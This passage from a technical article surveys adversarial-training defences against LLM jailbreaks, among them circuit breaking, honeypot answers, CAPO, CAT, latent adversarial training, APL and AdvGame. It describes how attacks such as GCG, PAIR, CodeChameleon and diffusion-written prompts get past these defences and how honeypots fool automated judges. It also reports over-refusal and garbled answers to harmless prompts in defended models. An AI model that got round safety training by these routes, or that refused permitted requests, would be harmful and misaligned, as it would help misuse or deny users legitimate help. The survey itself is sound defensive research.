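| Triplet loss | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The triplet loss clearly beats circuit breaking here, but the evidence for hard-negative mining is weak. The embedding test used 41 requests, each attacked in six ways, and counted the most harmful result for each request. Mining reduced the number of requests for which an attack succeeded from five to two when scored with StrongREJECT, but raised it from 27 to 31 when scored with HarmBench.

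The judges differ partly because HarmBench's judge often labels an answer based on its opening. A model with disrupted representations may begin by complying and then produce nonsense, in which case HarmBench's judge labels the attack successful and the other labels it a failure.

The evidence for separating benign representations from the harmful cluster is also mixed. Without the separation term and mining, the embedding attack scored 7.3% on StrongREJECT, lower than with the full triplet loss, but the full loss did better against optimised strings. On Mistral-7B, replacing circuit breaking with the triplet loss lowered the StrongREJECT score from 41.5% to 34.2% but raised the HarmBench score from 85.4% to 97.6%.

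Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell only from 75.4% to 74.3% on Llama-3, but such tests can miss damage elsewhere. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defended models answered harmless prompts with gibberish, using a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals. Circuit breaking garbled 77% of the answers on Llama-3 and 22.1% on Mistral. The triplet method garbled 33.6% on Mistral and raised over-refusal by 17.6 percentage points. An ordinary over-refusal test would miss the garbled answers, since gibberish isn't a refusal. Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting their own defence, but their result is plausible because a method that breaks harmful representations is most likely to misfire on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

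### Two ways to bring in preferences

One option is to keep ordinary preference pairs and add a loss term on the hidden layers, as *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does with DPO. Two small networks, one for preferred answers and one for rejected answers, learn to distinguish the trained model's final-layer representations from the reference model's, and to tell good answers from bad ones. The language model learns to make its representations harder to distinguish from the reference model's. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest between networks, not to jailbreaks. The method aims to improve answers in general, and its added term keeps representations close to the reference model's, whereas circuit breaking pushes harmful representations away.

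Simko, Pandey and colleagues instead used preferences to rank two bad answers. Their "honeypots" stay roughly on topic and look harmful to automated judges but are of little practical use. One honeypot for a request about malware begins by telling the user to tap the Ctrl keys a few times. For the school-network question, a honeypot might confidently explain how to disable the security settings by renaming the printer. The best outcome is still a refusal, but if an attack succeeds, the model should produce the printer advice rather than a working method.

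The harmful answers came from the circuit-breaking data, about 5,000 prompts with responses. A version of Qwen-3 8B without its safety training wrote the honeypots, under instructions to sound cooperative, avoid real tools and include steps that wouldn't work. The preference label therefore comes from how each answer was made, as in contrastive distillation, rather than from someone comparing the two.

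The researchers then checked 1,000 answers of each kind with several judges:

| Judge | Harmful answers flagged | Honeypots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.2% | 90.6% |
| JailJudge | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.9% | 84.3% |
| WildGuard | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, asked about practical use | 78.2% | 36.1% |

The first four judges barely distinguish the two sets, and two of them flag honeypots slightly more often than harmful answers. The last judge was instructed to look for concrete help and to recognise honeypots. People drew a similar distinction, rating the harmful answers 3.38 for practical usefulness and the honeypots 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 4. Honeypots are less useful on average, but the last judge still found usable help in over a third of them.

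The hope is to make automated misuse harder. An attacker who searches for jailbreaks with a weak judge would collect many worthless answers and need a better judge, or a person, to sort them.

### The honeypot loss

The simpler of the two versions works on answer probabilities. It starts from an answer's average log-probability per token,

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

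where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by length keeps a long answer from scoring worse merely because it is long. With $y_h$ for the harmful answer and $y_p$ for the honeypot, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{benign}} + \max\big(0,\ \tau + s_\theta(x,y_h)\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\ \tau + s_\theta(x,y_p)\big)^2 + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{benign}}$ keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. The next two terms penalise the harmful answer and the honeypot alike whenever they are too probable. At the default threshold, $\tau = 5$, the penalty vanishes once the score is below −5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.7%. The last term ranks the two:

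$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_p) - s_\theta(x,y_h) - m\big]\Big)$$

Without the margin $m$, this loss would be $\log 2$ when the two answers had equal scores. With the default margin of 0.5, it falls to $\log 2$ only when the honeypot's typical token probability is about 1.65 times the harmful answer's. With $\beta = 2$ and both scores at −5.5, the loss is 1.31. If the honeypot's score rises to −5.2 and the harmful answer's falls to −6, the loss drops to 0.44. Both answers are still improbable enough to incur no penalty, so a model can satisfy all three terms at once.

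Those penalties matter because the preference term controls only the gap between the two bad answers, not how probable either becomes. Preference training can backfire even when it is meant to teach refusal. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, DPO moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The thresholds limit how probable the winning answer can become before it is penalized.

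Unlike DPO, the preference term has no reference model. The original model usually finds honeypots much less probable than harmful answers, because many of the honeypots' sentences make no sense. Suppose it scores the honeypot at −4 and the harmful answer at −1.5, and training changes these to −3 and −2. The harmful answer is still more probable, but the gap has moved by 1.5 in the honeypot's favour, and ordinary DPO measures only that change. With the same $\beta$ and margin, the loss would be only 0.13 with a reference model but is 3.05 without one, so training continues.

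The second version applies the breaking loss from circuit breaking to the hidden representations of both harmful answers and honeypots, and keeps those of benign text and refusals from changing. It adds the same preference term and keeps a probability threshold for both kinds of bad answer. Without the threshold, training might change the hidden representations enough to satisfy the breaking loss while leaving harmful answers probable.

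### Results under attack

The adaptive attacker was a language model trained with reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests. It could also supply up to the first 50 characters of the reply. The researchers chose the honeypot settings using embedding attacks, then tested the chosen models against the adaptive attacker without further tuning, so the adaptive results are the fairer test. Each figure below is the average attack success rate over HarmBench, WildGuard, JailJudge and the usefulness judge.

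| Model and defence | Embedding attack | With honeypots | Adaptive attacker | With honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, thresholds | 51.6% | 30.6% | 78.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breaking | 51.8% | 46.5% | 47.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen-3 8B, thresholds | 33.1% | 25.9% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, circuit breaking | 45.8% | 32.6% | 72.8% | 55.1% |

Honeypots helped in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception matters because circuit breaking without honeypots was the best defence for Llama-3 against the adaptive attacker. Adding honeypots in this case also raised the share of requests that got usable answers from 12.7% to 20.0%, according to the usefulness judge. Simko, Pandey and colleagues note that they chose the strongest preference setting for this model by tuning on embedding attacks. That setting seems to have been a poor choice against a different attacker.

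The averages also include a judge explicitly told to pass honeypots. For Qwen-3 with circuit breaking, that judge's figure dropped from 44.4% to 8.3%. Averaging only the other three judges gives a smaller drop, from about 82% to 71%. WildGuard's figure fell only slightly, from 97.1% to 93.7%, which isn't surprising because it flags honeypots as readily as real harm.

Honeypots did worse against an attacker who had access to the model's internals and trained two artificial input vectors on usable harmful answers. Adding honeypots weakened three of the four defences. On Llama-3 with circuit breaking, average attack success rose from 77% to 92%, but on Qwen-3 it fell from 77% to 53%. These tests covered only 41 requests.

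### More harmful answers, but fewer usable ones

An ablation varied the strength of the preference term in the threshold defences. It used embedding attacks, and the results are averaged over both models. HarmBench's judge classified each answer as harmful or not. The usable share is the attack success rate measured by the usefulness judge divided by the rate measured by HarmBench's judge. The last column is the product of the two columns before it, a rough overall rate of usable harm.

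| Preference term | Harmful success | Usable share | Usable harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 58.1% | about 34% |
| Weak ($w=0.5$, $\beta=1$, $m=0$) | 54.7% | 46.5% | about 25% |
| Medium ($w=0.5$, $\beta=2$, $m=0.5$) | 59.5% | 47.1% | about 28% |
| Strong ($w=2$, $\beta=5$, $m=1$) | 66.4% | 43.2% | about 29% |

The strong preference term changed the content of the failures as its designers intended, but it also made failures more frequent. A developer would reject it based on HarmBench's verdicts alone, but would prefer it to no preference term if usable harm were the only concern. The weak term does better still on usable harm and also slightly lowers harmful success.

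A detail of the training may explain the rise. The researchers treated the harmful answer's score as fixed when computing the gradient of the preference term, so the term acts only by making honeypots more probable. Honeypots begin with the same kind of cooperative opening as harmful answers and share much of their vocabulary, so strongly raising the probability of honeypots could easily make harmful answers more likely too, although the ablation doesn't test this.

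Human ratings support the finding that the content changed. Six AI safety researchers from outside the team rated answers that the adaptive attacker had obtained from Qwen-3 8B. With honeypots, average usefulness on the same 0-to-4 scale fell from 2.43 to 1.71 for the threshold defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 for circuit breaking. Some of the second drop came from refusals, which rose from 25% to 57% of the answers. If every refusal scored zero, the average for the remaining answers would have fallen from about 2.6 to 2.0. Honeypots would then have made non-refusals less useful as well as less frequent, but the drop in their usefulness would be smaller than the overall averages suggest.

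Adding honeypots did little harm to ordinary ability, lowering accuracy by at most about 1.5 points on tests of science, common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. Llama-3 with circuit breaking scored higher in mathematics with honeypots (72.7%) than without them (69.7%), though still below the original model (75.4%). Truthfulness scores mostly held steady or improved, which is some reassurance that the model had not learned to give confident nonsense to everyone. The largest drop was 1.8 points, on one truthfulness score for Qwen-3 with circuit breaking.

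### How convincing should a honeypot be?

Simko, Pandey and colleagues made four more sets of honeypots, ranging from obvious nonsense to structured and persuasive answers, and trained threshold defences on each. For Llama-3, the persuasive honeypots worked best. Under the adaptive attacker, the share of harmful answers that were usable was 100% after training on the most nonsensical set and 46.7% after training on the most persuasive set. For Qwen-3, the share stayed between 69% and 78%, with no clear trend.

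The Llama-3 result resembles the earlier finding about hard negatives: training on an answer far from anything the model would say under attack has little effect on what it does say. The persuasive honeypots were closer to the real harmful answers, as measured by sentence embeddings, but the usefulness judge also found usable help in 76% of them, compared with 14.5% of the most nonsensical set. When the honeypots contain usable help, the preference term may be teaching the model to favour one harmful answer over another.

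## How is an adversarial perturbation put inside a preference loss?

The perturbation goes into the prompt given to the model being trained, and the preference loss keeps almost the same form. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced this design as continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO). They also introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which uses the same attack with a simpler loss. CAPO and CAT run an attack at every training step, whereas the honeypot defences faced attacks only in testing.

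### The attack

CAT's loss on a harmful prompt is the sum of the "toward" loss for the safe answer, $y_w$, and the "away" loss for the harmful answer, $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \underbrace{-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}}\ +\ \underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}}$$

The attack adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$, so the altered prompt, $x+\delta^*$, usually isn't text that anyone could type. The search looks for the additions that make the harmful answer most probable:

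$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon}\ \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta)$$

The bound $\epsilon$ limits how far each embedding can move. For CAPO, it was 5% or 10% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. The search takes ten steps, each following the sign of the gradient. Training then updates the weights on the altered prompt.

This attack raises only the harmful answer's probability and does not take the safe answer's into account, whereas the attack in the minimax formula raises the whole loss. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest computing a separate attack against the safe answer, which would take more computation, but they did not try it.

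### Both answers in one loss

Let $g$ be the log-probability of the safe answer minus that of the harmful one, so that a high $g$ means a strong preference for refusing. CAPO depends on

$$h = g_\theta(x+\delta^*) - g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$$

which compares the trained model under attack with the reference model on the clean prompt. DPO would minimise $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. CAPO instead uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Xhonneux and colleagues chose because it overfits less:

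$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but the IPO loss is lowest at a target value of $h$. At $\beta = 0.25$ the target is 2, and the loss rises again if $h$ goes past it.

The published formula has a minus sign in front of the loss. DPO needs that sign because training should maximise $\log\sigma(\beta h)$, but a squared loss should be minimised without it. Followed literally, the formula would push $h$ down from any starting point below 2, training the model towards the harmful answer. In the experiments, the square itself was evidently minimised, since the trained models became safer. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) repeats the minus sign.

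As an invented example, suppose the reference model gives the refusal to the school-network question a log-probability of −5 and the break-in advice −40, so $g_{\mathrm{ref}} = 35$. Before training, the attack changes these to −25 and −20. Then $g_\theta = -5$, $h = -40$ and the loss is 1,764. The loss reaches zero when $g_\theta = 37$, for instance with log-probabilities of −4 and −41. Minimising the loss therefore trains the model to favour the refusal slightly more under attack than the reference model did without one.

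This is why the reference model should see the clean prompt. If it saw the altered one, $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would be −5 and the loss would reach zero at $g_\theta = -3$, where the break-in advice is still about 20 times as probable as the refusal. In practice, Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking the reference model's prompt as well made training with the DPO loss unstable. They suspect that the clean prompt gives roughly the right log-probabilities for the safe answer.

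DPO's derivation also holds after the change. Both answers share the same altered prompt and the same clean prompt, so the normalising sum still cancels, which isn't guaranteed when a loss compares one answer under two images.

### Doing without ordinary conversations

In the same notation, the adversarial part of CAT's loss is $-g_\theta(x+\delta^*)$. It has no target value, so it keeps falling as the model refuses more firmly. In early experiments, models with a very high away loss generally stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore has cut-offs beyond which training barely lowers either term further, and adds a utility loss, which is ordinary supervised training on harmless conversations. Seven of every eight training examples are harmless.

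CAPO trains only on harmful prompts, so nothing in its loss directly preserves the model's answers to ordinary ones. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the loss implicitly penalises divergence from the original model, which keeps the trained model from refusing everything. The finite target for $h$ probably does much to prevent this too, because once $h$ reaches it, refusing more firmly no longer lowers the loss.

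### Compute, robustness and utility

The earlier method R2D2 uses GCG to find suffixes made of real tokens, then trains on them. Its training took about 165.6 million forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 552,960 for CAPO (about 299 times fewer) and 234,000 for CAT (about 708 times fewer). The saving in money appears smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

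Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAPO on two small models and CAT on five. The attack columns show success rates, and MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of 10.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
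| Gemma-2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% | 6.27 |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 6.04 |

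(The original table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the paper's text attributes the same PAIR result to CAT.)

CAPO looks excellent on Phi-3, but on Gemma it is no better than CAT overall. Conversation quality dropped for every model, by more than a point for Gemma and Zephyr. The R2D2 version of Zephyr answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. Earlier tests had missed this weakness because they measured usefulness without the chat formatting.

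The most informative experiment is a control that used IPO without the perturbation. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one test request each, so the gains came from the perturbation, not from the preference loss. Finding the perturbation can also take very little compute. With one search step instead of ten, CAPO still cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, though general ability fell slightly more than with ten.

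These tests used only 40 harmful behaviours. An attack that worked 5% of the time would have about a 13% chance of failing on all 40, so CAPO's 0% success rates on Phi-3 don't show that the model is unbreakable. Training was also narrow, because the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that" and most of the harmful prompts were commands such as "Tell me how to...". A model can partly satisfy the loss by learning to give that answer to commands of that kind. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this while talking with their models and rewrote the harmful requests politely. The success rate of the polite versions fell from 25% to 0% on Phi-3 with CAPO, but rose from 5% to 10% on Gemma.

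Zhang and colleagues later retrained both methods on larger models. These are average attack success rates over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, again on 40 behaviours:

| Model | No defence | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 0% |

CAPO did best on Llama-2, which Meta had already trained for safety, and poorly on the other two. After CAPO training, Mistral still complied with 67.5% of plain harmful requests. Poor tuning may partly explain this, because Xhonneux and colleagues published full CAPO settings only for Gemma and Phi-3. Another possible reason is that CAPO measures progress relative to the reference model. If the reference model strongly favours the harmful answer, the trained model can reach the target while still favouring that answer.

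Zhang and colleagues also changed how training combines the losses from different prompts. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the plain average with a worst case over reweighted versions of the training data. In practice, each prompt gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\mathcal{L}/\tau)$, much as a contrastive loss gives more weight to hard negatives. If two prompts have losses of 4 and 1, the one with the higher loss gets 95% of the weight at $\tau = 1$ and 57% at $\tau = 10$. The best version recomputes $\tau$ at every step.

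WARDEN lowered CAPO's average attack success rate on Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. On Zephyr, the rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered dropped from 97.5% to 47.5%. So keeping a model close to the reference model on harmful prompts does not always keep it answering harmless ones.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

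Latent adversarial training applies the same attack deeper in the model. It adds the perturbation to the hidden representations at some layer and trains the model to answer safely anyway. The targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) searches for a bounded perturbation that steers the model towards a particular harmful answer. Most of its training examples consist of a prompt with a harmless and a harmful answer, the same form as a preference pair.

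Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that targeted attacks are too narrow, because each search finds one perturbation that produces one kind of harmful behaviour, usually direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also get models to role-play, write code or switch language. Their method searches for many perturbations at once without a harmful target, and optimises them to have effects that are large and differ from one another.

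The inner level of the method optimises $K = 64$ directions, $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each of length 1. It adds one direction at a time, multiplied by a fixed strength, to every token's representation at layer 10, then measures how far the representations at layer 20 have moved. Averaging that movement over eight harmful prompts gives a vector $c_k$ for each direction. The search then maximises

$$\lVert C \rVert_*, \qquad C = [c_1,\dots,c_K]$$

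where $\lVert C\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Take two directions whose average effects each have length 3. If the effects are identical, the norm is about 4.2, and if they are at right angles, it is 6. Averaging over prompts before taking the norm also favours directions that have the same effect on every prompt.

At the outer level, training adjusts the model with these directions in place:

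$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{outer}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{harmful}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, v_k)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{benign}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, v_k)\big)\big]$$

The KL term compares the two models token by token along the original model's answer. Removing the target leaves the method without a harmful answer to use as the rejected half of the preference pair, so the loss has no away term. The method is therefore supervised refusal training under attack.

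The inner objective also has no term for harm. It works because the model normally refuses these prompts, so a large enough change tends to stop it from refusing. In one recorded search, the share of harmful answers rose from 17% with random directions to 67% after nine steps, and the variety of meanings among the harmful answers, measured as an entropy, rose from 0.07 to 0.70.

Chen and colleagues tested the method against seven attacks. The harmfulness figures below are average StrongREJECT scores out of 100, which reflect how harmful each answer is, so they are not success rates. The CodeChameleon attack disguises the request as a coding task. The win rate compares answers with the original model's.

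| Model and training | Seven attacks, average | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal | Win rate | Academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 50% | 79.4% |
| Targeted | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 47.5% | 75.1% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 50% | 63.9% |
| Targeted | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 46.3% | 61.9% |
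| Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 47.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 50% | 58.1% |
| Targeted | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 47.0% | 56.8% |
| Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 48.5% | 57.3% |

The coding attack fits the narrowness argument best. Targeted training hardly affected its score, while target-free training cut it by about two thirds. This one attack accounts for most of target-free training's advantage on Llama-3. Without it, the averages would be 3.5 for target-free training and 4.5 for targeted training. Target-free training caused less over-refusal than targeted training, but still about doubled the original rate on Qwen and Llama-3 and more than tripled it on Mistral. The true increase may be larger, because the training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same benchmark, though none of the test prompts.

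A further experiment on Qwen supports the claim that variety among the directions matters. Training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both did better than training with one targeted direction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding fixed vectors produces only representations close to the original, while real jailbreaks may have more complicated effects.

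### From altered vectors to real text

An attacker who can only type has to use real tokens, so robustness to altered embeddings is useful against such an attacker only if it carries over to token-level attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between their Gemma models' losses under the embedding attack and under GCG, a token-level attack. That correlation and the reported p-value of 0.0075 imply a sample of only four models.

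Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical reason to expect some carry-over. They study a simplified transformer that reads $N$ worked examples of a linear regression and predicts the next value. An attacker may change the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. After training with embedding perturbations of size $\epsilon$, the expected error under attack is at most

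$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given matrix, a larger $\epsilon$ lowers the first term. But this is an upper bound on the error, and its second term doesn't shrink. The attacker in the theory also changes lists of real numbers, so the result leaves out the hardest part of the question, which is the jump from continuous vectors to separate words.

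Fu and Wang also ran CAT on six real models, and it stopped many text attacks. On Mistral, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%. However, the share of Mistral's answers to ordinary requests that a judge preferred to those of a fixed older model also fell, from 91.0% to 15.8%. With such a large drop, the added robustness is weak evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

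Dékány and colleagues retrained four models with CAT and counted a behaviour as broken if any of seven kinds of text attack succeeded. The attacks broke between 67.5% and 92.5% of behaviours, depending on the model. On Llama-3-8B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's barely changed, going from 67.5% without any defence to 70% with CAT. PAIR rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix, so its prompts may be far from any that training covered.

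For half of the training batches, MixAT rewords the harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version. It perturbs the original request in the rest. On Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful behaviours elicited by at least one attack was 82.5% with CAT, 70% with rewording alone, 37.5% when batches alternated between the two, and 25% with MixAT. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model raised MixAT's figure to 52.5%, so it matters that attacks are generated against the current model during training. MixAT's weakness is over-refusal. The trained model answered only 40% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, compared with 98% before training.

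The hardest test comes from Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the start of a harmful answer, it writes natural-sounding prompts that might have led to it. These prompts usually contain no optimised gibberish, and many work on several models. Hu and colleagues tried them, along with other attacks, on 100 harmful behaviours. These are success rates on Llama-3-8B:

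| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Diffusion-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% |
| Diffusion-written prompts and CAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% |

CAT and latent training stop nearly all the attacks in the first three columns but almost none in the last. Hu and colleagues removed the bound $\epsilon$ from CAT and limited the attack only by its number of steps, so a tight bound does not explain the failure. They argue that perturbation protects the region around each training prompt, and that a natural rewording, such as putting the request in the past tense, can fall outside all those regions.

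Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), is in the last row of the table. It generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 that attack the original model most effectively, and applies CAT to those. Training on the diffusion-written prompts without perturbation leaves the model vulnerable to random variations, so the two kinds of training address different failures. In a separate comparison of prompt selection, the model resisted 78% of diffusion-written attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, but only 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

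DAT's 32% comes from an easier test than CAT's 88%, because DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that wrote the attacks. DAT also still aims every perturbation at a fixed harmful answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DAT lowered CodeChameleon's score on Llama-3 only from 22.3 to 19.0, while target-free training lowered it to 8.3. Chen and colleagues did not test their method on diffusion-written prompts, and neither Hu and colleagues nor Dékány and colleagues included CAPO in their comparisons. The evidence that perturbation training fails on natural rewordings therefore comes from CAT and latent training, and it is unknown whether CAPO's preference loss would do better.

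## What changes when the attacker is a second language model?

When a second language model is the attacker, the attacks become readable text, and the attacker can learn from its successes. Training on perturbed embeddings did badly against natural rewordings, which this attacker can write. The attacker can also reword a harmless request until the defending model refuses it, so training can target needless refusals as well as harmful answers. But someone has to check the rewrites, because a language model can change what a prompt asks for, whereas a bounded perturbation stays near the original.

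### Scoring attacks with the defender's own probabilities

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, keep both answers in each preference pair and have an attacker model rewrite the prompt. Their method, APL, scores a rewrite $x'$ without any judge:

$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x')}$$

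The first term measures how strongly the rewrite makes the defender favour the rejected answer. The second subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the same measure for the reference model. The attacker generates eight rewrites of each prompt, then trains with DPO on a preference pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The defender also trains with DPO, using the highest-scoring rewrite as the prompt and keeping the original two answers. The cycle then repeats with a new batch.

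The attacker can't exploit a judge's blind spots because there is no judge. But the score covers only two stored texts, so a rewrite that gets the defender to give the same break-in advice in different words may receive a very low one.

At $\alpha = 1$ the reward equals $\Delta(x',y_l) - \Delta(x',y_w)$, the quantity inside the DPO loss with its sign flipped, so the best rewrite is the one with the highest DPO loss, as in the minimax formula. Yet this setting did worst, with a judge finding the trained model's answers more harmless than the original model's in 65.0% of comparisons, against 83.3% at $\alpha = 0.2$. A likely reason is that the defender starts as a copy of the reference model, so at $\alpha = 1$ every rewrite initially scores zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. But the comparison used only 60 prompts, and values of 0.1 and 0.4 both gave 71.7%, so some of the lead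 at 0.2 may be due to chance.

These results are for Mistral-7B, trained on human judgements of harmlessness. In the second column, another language model rewrites the request. In the third, that model also receives examples of successful attacks.

| Training | Plain requests | Rewritten | Rewritten with examples | GCG | Needless refusals (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 46.3% | 43.8% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
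| DPO | 32.5% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| CAPO | 33.8% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| APL, untrained attacker | 31.3% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| APL, reward model as judge | 22.5% | 23.3% | 22.5% | 48.8% | 38.4% |
| APL | 11.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

Rewrites from an untrained attacker added almost nothing to plain DPO. Training the attacker produced the gain, but also led to twice as many needless refusals as the original model. Neither result is surprising, because APL trains on no separate set of harmless requests and its reward doesn't measure whether a rewrite still asks for the same thing. If the attacker rewrites the school-network question into one about resetting a home router, the defender still learns to prefer the refusal. APL changed much less on Llama-3-8B, which already resisted most of these attacks. The largest drop in attack success was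 from 17.5% to 6.3%, for rewriting with examples.

### One training step of AdvGame

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, add the missing checks. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models on plain requests from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that also contains disguised versions of both kinds. A training step starts from one of these requests, the seed, and goes as follows:

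1. The attacker, which knows whether the seed is harmful, writes two rewrites of it. For a harmful seed it aims to get a useful answer, and for a harmless one it aims to get a refusal.
2. A judge model checks whether each rewrite is faithful, meaning that it keeps the intent of the seed.
3. The defender answers each faithful rewrite twice. It sees only the rewrite, so it has to work out for itself whether the request is harmful.
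4. The judge compares the two answers to each rewrite. For a harmful seed, the better answer is the one that steers away from the request. For a harmless seed, it is the one that complies.
5. The judge takes the winning answer to each rewrite and compares the two, this time with the opposite criterion. The rewrite behind the winner becomes the attacker's preferred text. If only one rewrite is faithful, it wins automatically, and if neither is, the step skips the seed.
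6. Both models take a DPO step, the defender on up to two pairs of answers and the attacker on one pair of rewrites.

The attacker's loss is the usual DPO loss, with rewrites in place of answers. Using the defender's winning answers in the fifth step trains the attacker against a slightly better defender than the current one, which helped a little in the experiments.

For harmful seeds, the judge's instructions favor "deflection" over plain refusal, which means engaging with the user while offering safe, related information. A flat refusal gets 3 to 5 points out of 10, an answer "leaking minor operational details while staying informative" gets 6 or 7, and a good redirection gets 8 to 10. On that scale, the leaky refusal to the school-network question scores higher than a curt refusal that leaks nothing. The defender can still learn the right behavior when one of its two answers is a clean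 redirection, but when neither is, the preference pair may reward a leak.

### Why the players' goals are not exact opposites

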